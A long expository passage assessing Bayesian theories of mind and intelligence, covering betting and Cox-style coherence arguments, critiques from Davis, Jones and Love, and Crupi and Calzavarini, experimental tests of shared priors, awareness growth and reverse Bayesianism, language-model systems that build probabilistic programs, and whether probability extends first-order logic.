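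So far, the argument covers only beliefs held at one time. The philosopher David Lewis devised a version for conditionalization, which can be applied to John from the blood test. Suppose a bookmaker knows that a positive result will make John 0.95 confident that he is ill, instead of the 0.33 that conditionalization requires. Before the test, John sells the bookmaker a ticket for 33 cents that pays $1 if he is ill, on the understanding that a negative result cancels the sale. If the result is positive, he buys an identical ticket from her for 95 cents. The two tickets cancel out, and he is down 62 cents. To make him lose after a negative result as well, she sells him, before the test, a ticket that pays 40 cents if the result is positive. A positive result has probability 0.0725, so the ticket's fair price is 0.0725 × 40, or about 3 cents. John now loses 25 cents after a positive result and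 3 cents after a negative one. The bookmaker can guarantee his loss only because she knows in advance how he will change his mind.

Norton's deeper complaint is that betting arguments replace the question scientists ask with a different one. Someone who wonders whether the motions of galaxies are good evidence that the universe will end in heat death is asking how the evidence and the hypothesis are related. The betting argument turns this into a question about her beliefs, and then into one about her actions.

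### Cox's theorem

The physicist Richard Cox published an argument in 1946 that involves no bets. It starts with the *plausibility* of a statement A given some information X, and assumes the following:

- Plausibility is a single real number, and logically equivalent statements have the same plausibility.
- The plausibility of "not A" given X depends only on the plausibility of A given X.
- The plausibility of "A and B" given X depends only on two numbers: the plausibility of B given X, and the plausibility of A given both B and X.
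- These dependences are smooth and run in the sensible direction, and there are enough statements for their plausibilities to fill the scale without gaps.

Cox's theorem is that anyone who meets these conditions is using probabilities, perhaps on an unusual scale. Plausibilities can always be converted into numbers from 0 to 1 that satisfy

P(A and B | X) = P(A | B and X) × P(B | X)

P(not A | X) = 1 − P(A | X)

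Someone who thinks in odds, for example, can convert odds of 3 to 1 into 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75.

The multiplication comes from a fact about the word "and". Let F be the unknown rule that combines the two numbers in the third assumption. "A and B and C" means the same whether one groups A with B first or B with C first, so F must give the same result either way:

F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

The only smooth, increasing rules that satisfy this equation are multiplication and rules that become multiplication after a change of scale. The theorem also depends on the condition about gaps. In 1999 the computer scientist Joseph Halpern constructed a counterexample with only finitely many possibilities.

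Norton thinks that the assumptions look necessary only to someone who already believes that degrees of belief are probabilities. One of his examples, from Daniel Ellsberg, uses two urns of 100 balls each. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other red and black balls in an unknown proportion. If a single number measures the plausibility of drawing red, then by symmetry it has to be one half for both urns. But Ellsberg suggested that most people would rather bet on the urn whose contents they know, so they seem to distinguish an even chance from ignorance. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, who developed Cox's approach, was dismissive of this sort of objection. He compared the reasoner to a mineralogist who classifies rocks by several properties but can still weigh them against each other to rank the rocks on a single scale. The comparison gives a reason to think that a single scale is possible,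 but not that a rational person must use one.

### Priests and Brazilian babies

Even if one accepts every premise, these proofs establish less than Bayesians often suggest. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (not the Davis of Bowers and Davis) argued in *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory* (2013) that they show only that *some* probabilistic model exists. The axioms rule out very little. With one conclusion and six pieces of evidence, for example, there are 64 combinations of evidence a person might have, including none, and the axioms allow any 64 numbers between 0 and 1 as the probabilities of the conclusion given each combination.

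Even when a probabilistic model exists, it may be useless. A general probabilistic model of 30 yes-or-no statements needs 2³⁰ − 1 numbers, more than a billion. Davis imagines a ten-question exam where the pass mark is five correct answers, 90% of those who pass get a job, and 90% of those who fail do not. Alice predicts that everyone who passes will be hired, and is right 90% of the time. Bob builds a network that connects each answer directly to the hiring decision, and needs about a million past applicants to estimate its 1,024 separate probabilities.

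Davis's main example is a pair of experiments. In one, a person who doesn't know that all Roman Catholic priests are men sees photographs of priests, all of them male, and says after each one how likely it is that all 400,000 priests are male. A prior that spreads belief evenly over every possible proportion of men won't do, because even after 1,000 photographs the posterior would be only 0.0025. The person must have started with some suspicion that the whole profession might be of one sex. So let the prior give probability p to "all male", the same p to "all female", and spread the rest evenly over the proportions in between. If the proportion of men is x, the probability that k random priests are all men is x^k, and the average of x^k over an even spread is 1/(k + 1). By Bayes' theorem, ignoring a tiny correction,

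P(all male | k men) = p / (p + (1 − 2p)/(k + 1))

When p is 0.1, this is one third after three photographs and 0.6 after eleven. People probably generalize faster than the model, but its behavior is roughly right.

The other experiment is identical, except that the photographs show babies born in Brazil last year. The sensible prior treats each baby as a separate coin toss. The probability that all of the roughly 5 million babies were boys starts at 1 in 2^5,000,000, and seeing one boy gives no evidence about the others. After eleven photographs of boys, someone who used the prior for priests would be 60% sure that no girls had been born in Brazil that year. If someone instead applied the coin-toss prior to priests, they could never generalize about them. Both people would be coherent, and no bookmaker could exploit them. Davis considers them far more irrational than people who violate the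 axioms by committing the *conjunction fallacy*, which is judging "A and B" more probable than A alone.

He also invents a subject whose confidence that all priests are male is 0.1 before the first photograph, 0.9 after one and after two, and 0.1 again after three. She can be coherent too, because she might have been almost certain beforehand that the experimenter would show exactly two photographs if all priests were male and none if they were not, and have given a longer series the same small chance in either case.

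A Bayesian can reply that a reasonable person is unsure which kind of situation she is in, and should divide her belief between the two models. If she starts at 50–50 and sees ten male priests in a row, the probability of the model that allows for an all-male profession rises above 0.99. Davis objects that the theorist invented this mixture after deciding what the answer should be, and that the model becomes more complicated the less a person knows. The Bayesian can answer the first objection if the person learned the mixture from experience, for example by noticing that some occupations exclude one sex and that about half the babies in every country are boys. But then her reasoning is good because of what she knows about jobs and babies, which the coherence theorems didn't supply.

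This is a serious problem for the ideal claim, because two people can both update perfectly while one reasons well and the other absurdly. Anyone who holds the claim has to attribute the difference to their priors and then explain what makes one prior better than another, as Solomonoff induction does by favouring hypotheses that a short computer program can express. Davis does grant the theorems a more modest use, accepting that the rules of probability are normally the right way to calculate once someone has a well-grounded probabilistic model.

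### One formula in many places

The other argument starts from the range of things Bayesian models describe, which includes word learning as well as vision and everyday predictions. Suppose a child knows of 100 dogs, 10 of them Dalmatians, and hears an unfamiliar word applied to a Dalmatian. If the word means "Dalmatian", the probability of picking that particular dog as the example is 1/10, and if it means "dog", it is 1/100. One example therefore favours the narrow meaning by 10 to 1, and three Dalmatians favour it by 1,000 to 1. A child who leans towards broad meanings could still guess "dog" after one example and switch to "Dalmatian" after three.

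*Probabilistic models as theories of children's minds* (Gopnik) proposes that children have causal models of the world and learn them partly through Bayesian inference. An example from reasoning is the card-turning problem that Oaksford and Chater reinterpreted. *Critique of pure Bayesian cognitive science* (Crupi and Calzavarini, 2023) describes how their model reproduces the order in which people prefer the cards (the vowel, the even number, the odd number, the consonant) if vowels and even numbers are rare, with typical probabilities of 0.22 for a vowel and 0.27 for an even number.

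Crupi and Calzavarini point out that the usual method of building such models, called *rational analysis*, almost guarantees success. A modeller specifies a goal and an environment, derives the best behaviour, compares it with the data, and revises the assumptions if the two don't match. *Is everyone Bayes?* (2011) goes further and sketches a proof that all behaviour is consistent with Bayesian rationality if priors, likelihoods and goals are unconstrained. By Bayesian standards, evidence supports a hypothesis only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. So if modellers would have produced a fitting model whether or not minds are Bayesian, the fit is weak evidence that minds are Bayesian. This objection does not apply to the ridge experiment, because its model could have failed.

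Crupi and Calzavarini also object to researchers' common habit of preferring a Bayesian model to a non-Bayesian one that fits the same data because it portrays people as rational. That people *ought* to reason in some way is no evidence that they do. Crupi and Calzavarini would rather researchers looked for new predictions, and they give the best-known case of the conjunction fallacy as an example. People read about Linda, a former philosophy student concerned with social justice, and most rank "bank teller and active feminist" as more probable than "bank teller". One explanation is that people respond to how strongly the description *supports* a statement, in the Bayesian sense of raising its probability, rather than to how probable the statement is. This Bayesian account of incoherent answers correctly predicts that fewer people will commit the fallacy with "bank teller and owns a pair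 of black shoes", even though Linda is more likely to own black shoes than to be a feminist.

Even if all the models are right, sharing a formula doesn't make them parts of one system, just as obeying Newton's laws doesn't make a clock and a bridge parts of one machine. The model of word learning has hypotheses about categories, the ridge model has hypotheses about heights, and neither uses the other's prior. Newell's mechanisms were supposed to "mesh together", so a theory of unified cognition would also have to explain how what a child learns about dogs affects what she sees, says and expects.

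### Explanation without mechanism

Matt Jones and Bradley Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, made a related criticism of the whole field. They argued that much Bayesian research tries to explain behaviour from rational principles alone, without psychological or neural mechanisms, and compared it to behaviourism, which also set them aside. They considered Bayesian inference itself conceptually trivial and located the strong assumptions in the hypotheses and in the approximations researchers use to calculate predictions. Researchers, they argued, often don't say which of these they mean as claims about the mind. Jones and Love added that few papers compare several Bayesian models of the same task, and that many Bayesian models restate earlier mechanistic theories.

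Chater, Goodman and colleagues (2011), in *The imaginary fundamentalists*, replied that these arguments would be a necessary correction if anyone practised Bayesian Fundamentalism, but that nobody does. They said that Bayesian researchers care a great deal about algorithms, representations and neural circuits, pay attention to the real environment, and compare models rigorously.

The film experiment partly supports each side, because its priors came from real records but its model did not specify how a student arrives at an answer. The reply also creates a problem for the mechanism claim. If the interesting content of a Bayesian theory is in its representations and algorithms, as both sides seem to agree, then unity has to be found in those rather than in the shared formula.

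### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has made the most ambitious attempt to derive everything from one principle. *Free energy* is a quantity from statistics that measures how badly a set of beliefs fits an observation. For beliefs Q about the hypotheses H, and an observation E,

free energy = D(Q, P(H | E)) − log P(E)

D measures how far Q is from the Bayesian posterior, and is zero when they are the same. The other term, −log P(E), is larger when the observation is more surprising. After John's positive test it is −log 0.0725, or 2.62 using natural logarithms. If he updates correctly, his free energy is 2.62, and if he settles on 50–50 instead, it is about 2.69.

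An organism can therefore lower its free energy by changing its beliefs, which brings them closer to the posterior, or by acting so that it observes what it expects. Friston argues that anything that keeps itself in existence can be described as doing this, which would bring perception, learning and action under one principle.

Critics object that the principle rules out too little. The theory treats preferences as expectations, so a woman who sits by a fire lowers her free energy because she expects to be warm. If she swims in a cold sea instead, a theorist can say that she expected to be cold. Friston accepts that no experiment could refute the principle, and compares it to the principle of least action in physics. But experiments can test particular theories of how the brain might follow the free energy principle. The best known is *predictive coding*, in which higher areas of the brain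 send predictions to lower ones, and the lower areas send back only the errors.

### Does reliance on priors carry over from task to task?

Researchers have used predictive coding to explain visual illusions, faces seen in clouds, hallucinations and delusions. If a single setting in the brain determined how much weight predictions get relative to sensory input, a person who relied heavily on predictions in one of these cases should also do so in the others.

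*No common factor for illusory percepts* (Lhotka, Ischebeck and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 82 healthy adults. The participants watched four ambiguous displays, such as a picture that looks like either a vase or two faces, and reported each switch between interpretations. They also searched for faces or letters in pictures that were sometimes pure noise, looked for figures in photographs of clouds, trees and man-made objects, and answered questionnaires about hallucinations and delusional ideas. People who saw more things that were not there also tended to report more delusional ideas, but neither tendency was related to how they saw the ambiguous displays. The paper concludes that predictions act independently at the sensory and cognitive levels. Similarly, within vision alone, *Is there a neural common factor for visual illusions?* reports little or no correlation in susceptibility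 across 13 illusions.

Weak correlations can also come from noisy measurements. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If the true correlation is 0.6 and each test has a reliability of 0.3, the observed correlation will be only about 0.18. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, found that in 24 tasks on suppressing automatic responses, the noise from trial to trial was about eight times the real variation between people. Those tasks did not measure priors, but short perceptual tests can have the same problem.

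Some experiments do find a connection. *Influence of Prior Beliefs on Perception in Early Psychosis* reports a correlation of 0.52 between the strength of perceptual and cognitive priors in healthy people, though only 0.24 when patients and people at risk of psychosis are included. In *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain*, Yazdanpanah, Jung and colleagues (2026) studied 111 people, who rated the pain of heat on their own arm, the pain of someone in a video, and the effort of mentally rotating an object. Before each trial, participants saw ten dots that supposedly showed other people's ratings but were random. High dots raised their own ratings in all three tasks. Among the 88 people who completed every task, the size of this effect correlated at 0.54 between the two pain tasks, 0.43 between others' pain and effort, and 0.29 between own pain and effort.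 These correlations are about as high as the reliability of the measurements allowed.

All three tasks used the same kind of dots and ratings, so the common factor could be a general openness to suggestion. The finding also fits poorly with the idea of a Bayesian mind, because the dots predicted nothing and a good Bayesian learner would have gradually learned to ignore them. Instead, their influence shrank only slightly over three days, because people learned less from experiences that contradicted the dots.

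A single Bayesian system need not rely on its priors equally in every task. In the ridge experiment, the best weight for sight depended on how noisy the picture was, and the weight of a prior should vary in the same way. Someone with sharp eyes and little knowledge of films should rely on the senses when judging what they see, and have only a vague prior when judging films. The correlations test whether people have a general habit of trusting expectations, which a unified Bayesian mind could have or lack.

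### Does the same prior serve more than one task?

A more direct test of unity is whether a person uses the same knowledge for different purposes. In *Cognitive Tomography Reveals Complex, Task-Independent Mental Representations*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2013) asked ten people to judge which of two computer-generated faces looked more familiar and, in a separate task, which of three faces was the odd one out. They used an ideal-observer model to infer each person's prior over faces from their answers, separately for each task. The priors differed greatly between people but were similar across the two tasks for the same person. A prior estimated from the familiarity judgements predicted odd-one-out choices as accurately as one estimated from the odd-one-out task itself. Assuming that people simply picked the most or least familiar face as the odd one out gave much worse predictions.

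This is the best evidence here for something shared, although it comes from ten people and one kind of object. *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour* reports on a larger sample, of 279 people. Their estimated prior expectations that an action would succeed correlated at 0.56 between the second blocks of two different tasks.

If people store a prior separately from the evidence, they should be able to combine it immediately with evidence whose reliability has changed. Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, used this prediction to distinguish Bayesian inference from a look-up table, in which a person has memorized a good response to each situation. Lin, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Are we really Bayesian?*, turned it into a score. Their participants moved a net to catch a coin thrown into a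 pond. They could learn from experience how accurate the thrower was (the prior), and five splashes showed roughly where the coin had landed (the evidence). In one experiment, participants practised with an accurate thrower and one spread of splashes, and with an inaccurate thrower and a different spread. Then the experimenters paired one of the throwers with the spread that participants had seen with the other.

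A score of 1 meant that a participant changed the weight they gave the splashes by as much as a Bayesian with the same estimates of the thrower and the splashes would have, and 0 meant no change. Participants who had learned about the throwers one at a time averaged 0.59 and those who had learned about both together averaged 0.46, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another experiment, people adjusted better to a new spread of splashes when it lay between two they had practised with than when it lay outside that range, but they fell short of the Bayesian standard in both cases. Someone relying purely on a look-up table would not have adjusted to the new pairings at all, while someone with a complete Bayesian model of the game could have handled any spread. People seem to have learned something in between, which worked best close to the conditions they had practised.

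## The set of possibilities: what the probabilities are assigned to

In the coin-catching game, the experimenters had fixed the hypothesis space in advance, because the coin had to be somewhere in the pond. The possibilities for a die roll are also fixed, since exactly one of six faces will end up on top. Nobody has a similar list for a whole life. A woman deciding whether to move to another city may later meet illnesses, friends and inventions that she couldn't name today. The first problem digikar99 lists with Bayesian models of general intelligence is that probability theory needs a well-specified set of possibilities and gives no way to assign a probability to an event outside it. The blogger also asks what the members of the set would be for a whole mind, and reports seeing no discussion of this in cognitive science.

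Even with a die, someone has to decide what counts as an outcome. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) discusses David Hume's example of a die with one mark on four faces and a different mark on the other two. If the six faces are equally probable, the first mark is twice as probable as the second. Someone who listed the two marks instead of the faces, and treated them as equally probable, would give each a probability of one half. The way the die is made is a clear reason to list the faces, but everyday problems rarely offer such a clear reason to prefer one list.

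### Small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage, whose book *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) is the source of much of modern Bayesian decision theory, recognized this difficulty. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and is holding a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Three acts and two states (good egg, rotten egg) give six consequences to compare, one of which is a six-egg omelette and a saucer to wash.

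Savage called a simplified situation like this a *small world*. Each of its states lumps together a vast number of possibilities from the *grand world*, which includes details the small world leaves out, such as whether a rotten egg makes a guest ill. Taken to its logical extreme, "look before you leap" would require a person to consider every state the world could be in and choose a single policy for the rest of her life. Savage thought this ridiculous. He said people can't fully apply the principle even to a picnic or a game of chess, so they have to isolate small problems and solve those. He had no general rule for choosing a good small world and suspected that it took judgement and experience.

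Conditionalization works only inside the small world. Suppose the cook taps the egg and it clinks because it is a china egg, which farmers use to encourage hens to lay. If the cook had given a china egg a probability of zero, Bayes' theorem would multiply the likelihood by zero, and the posterior would be zero. If the cook had never thought of china eggs, there would be no prior to multiply. And if neither a good egg nor a rotten one could make that sound, the evidence would have probability zero and the formula would divide by zero. In Wu's mathematical terms, conditionalization changes the probabilities of a fixed collection of events but adds no events to it. The AI researcher Pei Wang objects more broadly to Bayesian AI because new knowledge may lie outside the set of possibilities.

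### When a new possibility turns up

Philosophers and economists say that someone undergoes *awareness growth* when they start to consider a possibility that was not in their hypothesis space. Suppose Rosa's car won't start. She is 0.6 confident that the battery is flat and 0.4 confident that the tank is empty. A neighbour then mentions that rats sometimes gnaw through the cables under the bonnet. Rosa had never considered this explanation, and she gives it a probability of 0.2. The probabilities of the two old hypotheses must now sum to 0.8.

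In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) propose that the original possibilities should keep their ratio when a new one is added. If Rosa gives damaged cables a probability of 0.2, her probability for the battery becomes 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and for the tank 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, which preserves the ratio of 3 to 2. The name fits because this reverses conditionalization. If Rosa then opens the bonnet and finds the cables intact, she sets the 0.2 to zero and scales the others up, returning to 0.6 and 0.4.

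The economists Karni and Vierø derive the rule from a person's choices. In their set of possibilities, each state specifies the consequence of every available act. Two acts and two consequences give 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to 3² = 9, while discovering a third act raises it to 2³ = 8. A new consequence adds states alongside the old ones. Columbus, for example, could plan for drowning, turning back or reaching India, but not for finding a new continent. A new act splits each old state into more specific ones. For example, Enrico Fermi's nuclear chain reaction in 1942 gave people a new way to produce electricity and explosions, which they already knew about.

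The proof assumes that the person maximizes expected utility at each stage and that a discovery doesn't change how she ranks gambles with known odds. Suppose Rosa would rather bet on a flat battery than on an empty tank, where either bet wins the same prize if she is right and nothing otherwise. For a new consequence, the main assumption is that hearing about rats should not reverse this preference, because the two bets pay the same if rats are to blame. If all such preferences stay fixed, so must the ratios between the old probabilities.

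None of this produces the 0.2. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory doesn't predict the probability of a newly discovered event, but deny that this is a serious limitation. They point out that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't supply the prior either, and that in both cases the missing numbers can be inferred from the person's preferences. This is a fair defence of a theory of choice, but it helps the ideal claim less, because an ordinary Bayesian needs an unexplained prior only once, whereas Rosa needs another unexplained number each time she thinks of something new.

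The probability of encountering something new can sometimes be estimated from experience. If a naturalist has caught 100 butterflies and 20 of them belong to species caught only once, a standard estimate by the statistician I. J. Good puts the probability that the next butterfly belongs to a new species at about 20/100, or 0.2. Anderson's model of sorting similarly gives some probability to a new category before anyone knows what will be in it. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) develops a theory of beliefs about meeting novel objects and shows what is needed for the old objects to keep their relative probabilities. These methods suit discoveries that arrive in a steady stream of similar cases, but they are little help in estimating how probable it was, in 1900, that physics would need something like quantum mechanics.

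### Should the old ratio survive?

A new idea can change how old evidence bears on old hypotheses, so keeping the ratio may be wrong, even though it seems cautious in Rosa's case, where she has learned nothing about batteries or petrol. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, ask whether the Bayesian habit of changing beliefs no more than necessary extends to such cases. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she said she had to work late. He concludes that they are probably having an affair, because mere friends would have no reason to hide a visit. Someone then suggests that they are planning his surprise birthday party. Now friends do have a reason to hide a visit, so "friends" should become more probable relative to "affair". Steele and Stefánsson conclude that the ratio rule is not generally right but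 that a more restricted principle is, according to a Stockholm University abstract for a talk on their joint work.

A defender of the rule could answer that "friends with no party to plan" keeps its old ratio to "affair", and that the whole gain belongs to the new possibility, "friends planning a party". But this requires deciding which of the finer possibilities is the old hypothesis "friends", and the philosopher Anna Mahtani (2021) showed that the choice can matter a great deal. In one of her cases, a guest is staying with Bob, a tenant who shares a flat with his landlord. The guest hears singing in the shower and gives Bob and the landlord a probability of 0.5 each of being the singer. "The singer is a tenant" also gets 0.5, because Bob is the only tenant the guest has in mind. Then it occurs to the guest that there might be another tenant, and he gives a probability of 0.2 to that tenant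 being the singer.

If the guest keeps the ratio of Bob to the landlord, each gets 0.4. But "a tenant" now has 0.6, so the ratio of "the landlord" to "a tenant" has changed from 1:1 to 2:3. To preserve that ratio instead, he would have to give the landlord 0.5 and Bob 0.3. Both ratios were among his old beliefs, but no assignment preserves both. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, takes such cases to show that awareness growth has two stages. People first have to revise their picture of the possibilities, and only then can they use a rule like reverse Bayesianism to extend their probabilities to it.

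Economists have loosened the rule in several ways. In Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), discovering a new consequence can rule out some of the old states. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) combines the ratio rule with ordinary conditioning, because people often become aware of something and learn facts about it at the same time. Schipper (2025) considers an agent who is not quite sure of her prior. The agent keeps several priors and uses the one she trusts most, so a discovery can lead her to switch priors and abandon the old ratios.

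People in experiments seem to do something similar. *Revising Beliefs in Light of the Unforeseen*, by Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, found no systematic departure from reverse Bayesianism when an unforeseen change left parts of the old situation in place. But the published version (2025) reports that when participants had reason to think the whole regime might have changed, they eventually replaced their old model with a completely different one. An earlier version, *Reverse Bayesianism*, adds that participants didn't seem to expect an unknown event when it was reasonably unforeseeable. The ratio rule therefore describes modest surprises quite well, but it doesn't specify when a surprise is big enough to require a new model, which a general intelligence would need to know.

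### Reserving room for "something else"

Rosa could have prepared for the neighbour's suggestion by including a *catch-all*, the hypothesis that the cause is something she hasn't thought of. Suppose she had started with 0.48 for the battery, 0.32 for the tank and 0.2 for "something else". When she hears about rats, she can move 0.15 of the 0.2 to them and leave 0.05 for further surprises, without changing the other two numbers. Some philosophers defend orthodox Bayesianism this way, arguing that anyone who can consider some hypotheses can also consider that they might all be false, so a new idea only divides a possibility that was already there.

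The difficulty comes with the next piece of evidence. Rosa turns the key and hears nothing at all. Suppose the probability of silence is 0.9 if the battery is flat and 0.1 if the tank is empty, since an empty tank doesn't usually stop the starter motor. To update, she also needs the probability of silence if the cause is something she hasn't thought of. If that is 0.9, her posterior for the battery is

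0.432 / (0.432 + 0.032 + 0.18) = 0.67

If the likelihood is 0.05, the 0.18 becomes 0.01 and the posterior is 0.91. She has no good way to choose between these likelihoods, because she doesn't know what she would be imagining.

Scientists face the same problem. Nineteenth-century astronomers found that Mercury's orbit was turning by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicted. They could estimate how probable this discrepancy was if an unseen planet existed, but not how probable it was given "some theory that nobody has formulated", a category that then included Einstein's 1915 explanation. The philosopher Wesley Salmon argued that assigning the second probability would require predicting the future course of science, and recommended comparing only the theories that scientists actually have. Rosa can do that with the battery and the tank, whose odds are 0.432 to 0.032,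 or 13.5 to 1, whatever the catch-all contains.

*Open-minded Bayesianism*, a framework by the philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn (2016), makes this restraint systematic. In one version, the catch-all stays in the equations, but its prior and likelihoods are symbols with no known value. In another, the reasoner leaves it out and states every probability as conditional on the truth being among the listed hypotheses. When someone thinks of a new hypothesis, the reasoner separates it from the catch-all, works out how probable it makes the evidence collected so far, and recalculates, much as careful scientists do. The reasoner therefore doesn't have to claim to know how well an unformulated theory would predict.

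Open-minded Bayesianism also gives up some of what made Bayesian updating attractive. Rosa can now say that she is 0.93 confident that the battery is the cause, assuming the cause is either the battery or the tank. Whether she should pay for a new battery depends on how confident she is without that assumption. Open-minded Bayesianism doesn't determine that, or when she should stop updating and look for a new idea.

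### A language that already contains every hypothesis

Another response is to make the space large enough to include everything anyone could think of. This takes only a short list of building blocks. For example, "is even", "is a multiple of 3", "and", "or" and "not" can be combined into an unlimited number of rules about numbers, such as "even and not a multiple of 3". A programming language goes much further, because its programs can express any pattern that a computer could generate. On this view, Rosa's hypothesis space always included the rats, because she could have described them using words she knew.

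But a learner's hypothesis space can contain a hypothesis that the learner isn't considering. A language with only ten symbols has 10²⁰ possible strings of length 20. Some other process has to find the useful ones, because Bayes' theorem can only score a hypothesis once it has been proposed. Wu cites the psychologist Amy Perfors, who distinguishes between a *latent* hypothesis space, which is everything the learner's language can express, and an *explicit* one, which is the set of hypotheses the learner is actually considering. Rosa's latent space may well have included rats, but that didn't help her until the neighbour spoke.

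A full account must also explain where the language itself comes from. To learn from examples that a word means "Dalmatian", as the child with the three dogs did, a learner must already be able to represent Dalmatians as a possible meaning. The philosopher Jerry Fodor concluded that nobody could acquire a basic concept by testing hypotheses, since the hypotheses would already contain it. He allowed that experience could produce concepts in some other way.

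A Bayesian can reply that most concepts are built from more basic ones. In a model by Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman, a simulated child learns what number words mean by combining simple operations into programs. The operations include checking whether a set has one member, taking a member away and moving to the next word in the counting sequence. After a little data, the child has separate rules for "one" and "two", and after more it switches to a single program that can count any set by calling itself repeatedly. Wu argues that if having a concept means that the child's language can express it, the child had it from the start and the model explains nothing new. If having a concept means being able to use it, the child acquires it when the search finds the right program. Wu accepts that this kind of acquisition is real, but it doesn't explain where the basic operations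 came from.

Wu treats a model of causal learning by Goodman, Tomer Ullman and Tenenbaum (2011) as a harder case. The model starts with logical vocabulary, some perceptual detectors and a symbol with no meaning. As it learns general laws, the symbol comes to play the role of "someone intervened here", so a fixed language can gain a new meaning. Wu grants that this is genuine learning, but observes that the detectors, which can include cues to agency, were supplied at the start. Wu's argument is therefore narrower than Fodor's. Updating alone doesn't produce the content of hypotheses, though a larger theory that includes updating might explain how people get it. Defenders of the mechanism claim would concede a lot by accepting this, because much of intelligence would then depend on the parts of the theory other than updating.

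### Building a small world for each question

A mind that can't hold every hypothesis at once could build a new small world whenever a question comes up. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, propose that people do this. Ideally, a person's answer A to a problem T would take account of everything she knows, K:

P(A | T, K)

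Calculating this is usually intractable, and wasteful because most of K is irrelevant to any one problem. Wong and colleagues suggest that people instead pick out the relevant knowledge, build a small model M from it, and calculate P(A | M).

They built a computer system that works this way, using a language model (Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters) to construct M. Suppose the system reads that Kay beat Avery at tug-of-war but pulled a shoulder muscle during the match, and has to predict Kay's next match. The language model first translates the facts and the question into code. It then writes out background knowledge in English, for example that stronger athletes pull harder and that a pulled muscle weakens someone in later matches, and lists which quantities depend on which. Finally, it turns all this into a *probabilistic program*, a program that makes random choices. In one such program,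 each athlete has a 5% chance of pulling a muscle in any match, and an injured athlete pulls with 70% of their usual strength in later matches.

From this point on, the calculation is Bayesian. The system runs the program many times and discards every run that contradicts the reported facts. If Kay wins the next match in 300 of 1,000 remaining runs, the probability that Kay wins is about 0.3. The program's random choices define the prior, and discarding runs conditions it on the reported facts.

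Wong and colleagues tested the system on stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. In the first experiment, 78 people read detailed explanations of how each sport worked. In the second, 80 people read much vaguer explanations and had to fill in the missing details. For the third, other participants added details they thought would change a prediction, such as an energy drink or a bad night's sleep, and 20 people judged the resulting stories. The system's answers generally agreed with people's about as well as one half of the participants agreed with the other half. The system also matched people more closely than the same language model did alone, whether the model answered directly or reasoned step by step first. The advantage was largest in the third experiment, where no model written in advance could have included all the new details. There was little difference for biathlon.

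The comparison suggests that the explicit model helped because the language model alone sometimes overreacted to upsets. One loss by a fast runner could cancel or reverse its judgment of who was faster, even when the other results favored that runner. People and the probabilistic programs gave the upset less weight, presumably because an off day could explain it.

The system's weaknesses were mostly in building the model. It had trouble when told, for instance, that Kai was fast until an ankle injury in match 4, because the example programs in its prompt had no way to represent the order of events. It could represent order once the researchers added an example, but it struggled to invent such building blocks itself. Wong and colleagues expected larger or specially trained models to do better. They also expected the leading reasoning models, which they did not test, to do better at the task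 without a probabilistic program. The human data were noisy, and all the stories were about sport, so the results support the general idea more than this particular version of it.

Other researchers use the same approach to analyse data. *RefineStat* (2025) describes a system in which a language model with at most 8 billion parameters writes a probabilistic program for a dataset. If statistical checks show that the program is unreliable, the language model rewrites the prior or the likelihood. In ordinary Bayesian updating, the prior and likelihood stay fixed while the data change the probabilities.

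These systems automatically build what Savage called small worlds. They show how a Bayesian calculation could contribute to thinking about almost anything, which lends some support to Bayesian models of human reasoning. They give less support to the mechanism claim, because the hypotheses are chosen by a process other than conditionalization over a fixed set. Two small worlds can also be inconsistent with each other. For example, a system might write one program in which stronger athletes try harder and another in which they don't. Each would be coherent on its own, but a bookmaker who took bets based on both could exploit the difference.

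### "Every" and "some"

In the tug-of-war programs, strength is a function that applies to any athlete, including one nobody has mentioned yet. Introductions to Bayesian reasoning usually rely on a simpler language, *propositional logic*, which treats each statement as a unit and joins units with "and", "or" and "not". Cox's theorem uses only this language.

Propositional logic treats "every raven is black" and "this raven is black" as separate units with no logical connection, so someone could give the general statement a probability of 0.9 and the particular one 0.2 without breaking any axiom. For a cage of three ravens, one could replace the general statement with "the first is black and the second is black and the third is black", but nobody has a list of all ravens. *First-order logic* solves this problem because it represents the parts of a statement, using variables that stand for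 things, predicates such as "x is a raven", and the quantifiers "for every x" and "for some x". The order of the quantifiers matters. "For every person, there is some woman who is that person's mother" is true, but swapping the quantifiers gives "there is some woman who is every person's mother", which is false.

David Chapman, a writer and former AI researcher, bases his essay *Probability theory does not extend logic* on this point. Jaynes had described probability theory as extended logic. Chapman argues that it extends only propositional logic, which is far too weak for most reasoning, and that the usual notation hides this limit. "P(flies | bird) = 0.9" looks like a general statement because readers supply a variable, taking it to mean that any x that is a bird flies with probability 0.9. This works for one variable but not for the statement about mothers, because the notation doesn't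 show which quantifier comes first.

The formula about birds is also ambiguous. It could mean that 90% of birds fly, or that someone is 0.9 confident that a particular bird called Tweety flies. Halpern, the computer scientist who found the counterexample to Cox's theorem, defined both meanings exactly in 1990. The first assigns probabilities to things in the world, and the second assigns them to possible worlds. Halpern also defined a logic that allows both, so probability and first-order logic can be combined. Chapman is still right that the axioms of probability don't do this by themselves, because the quantifiers have to come from logic.

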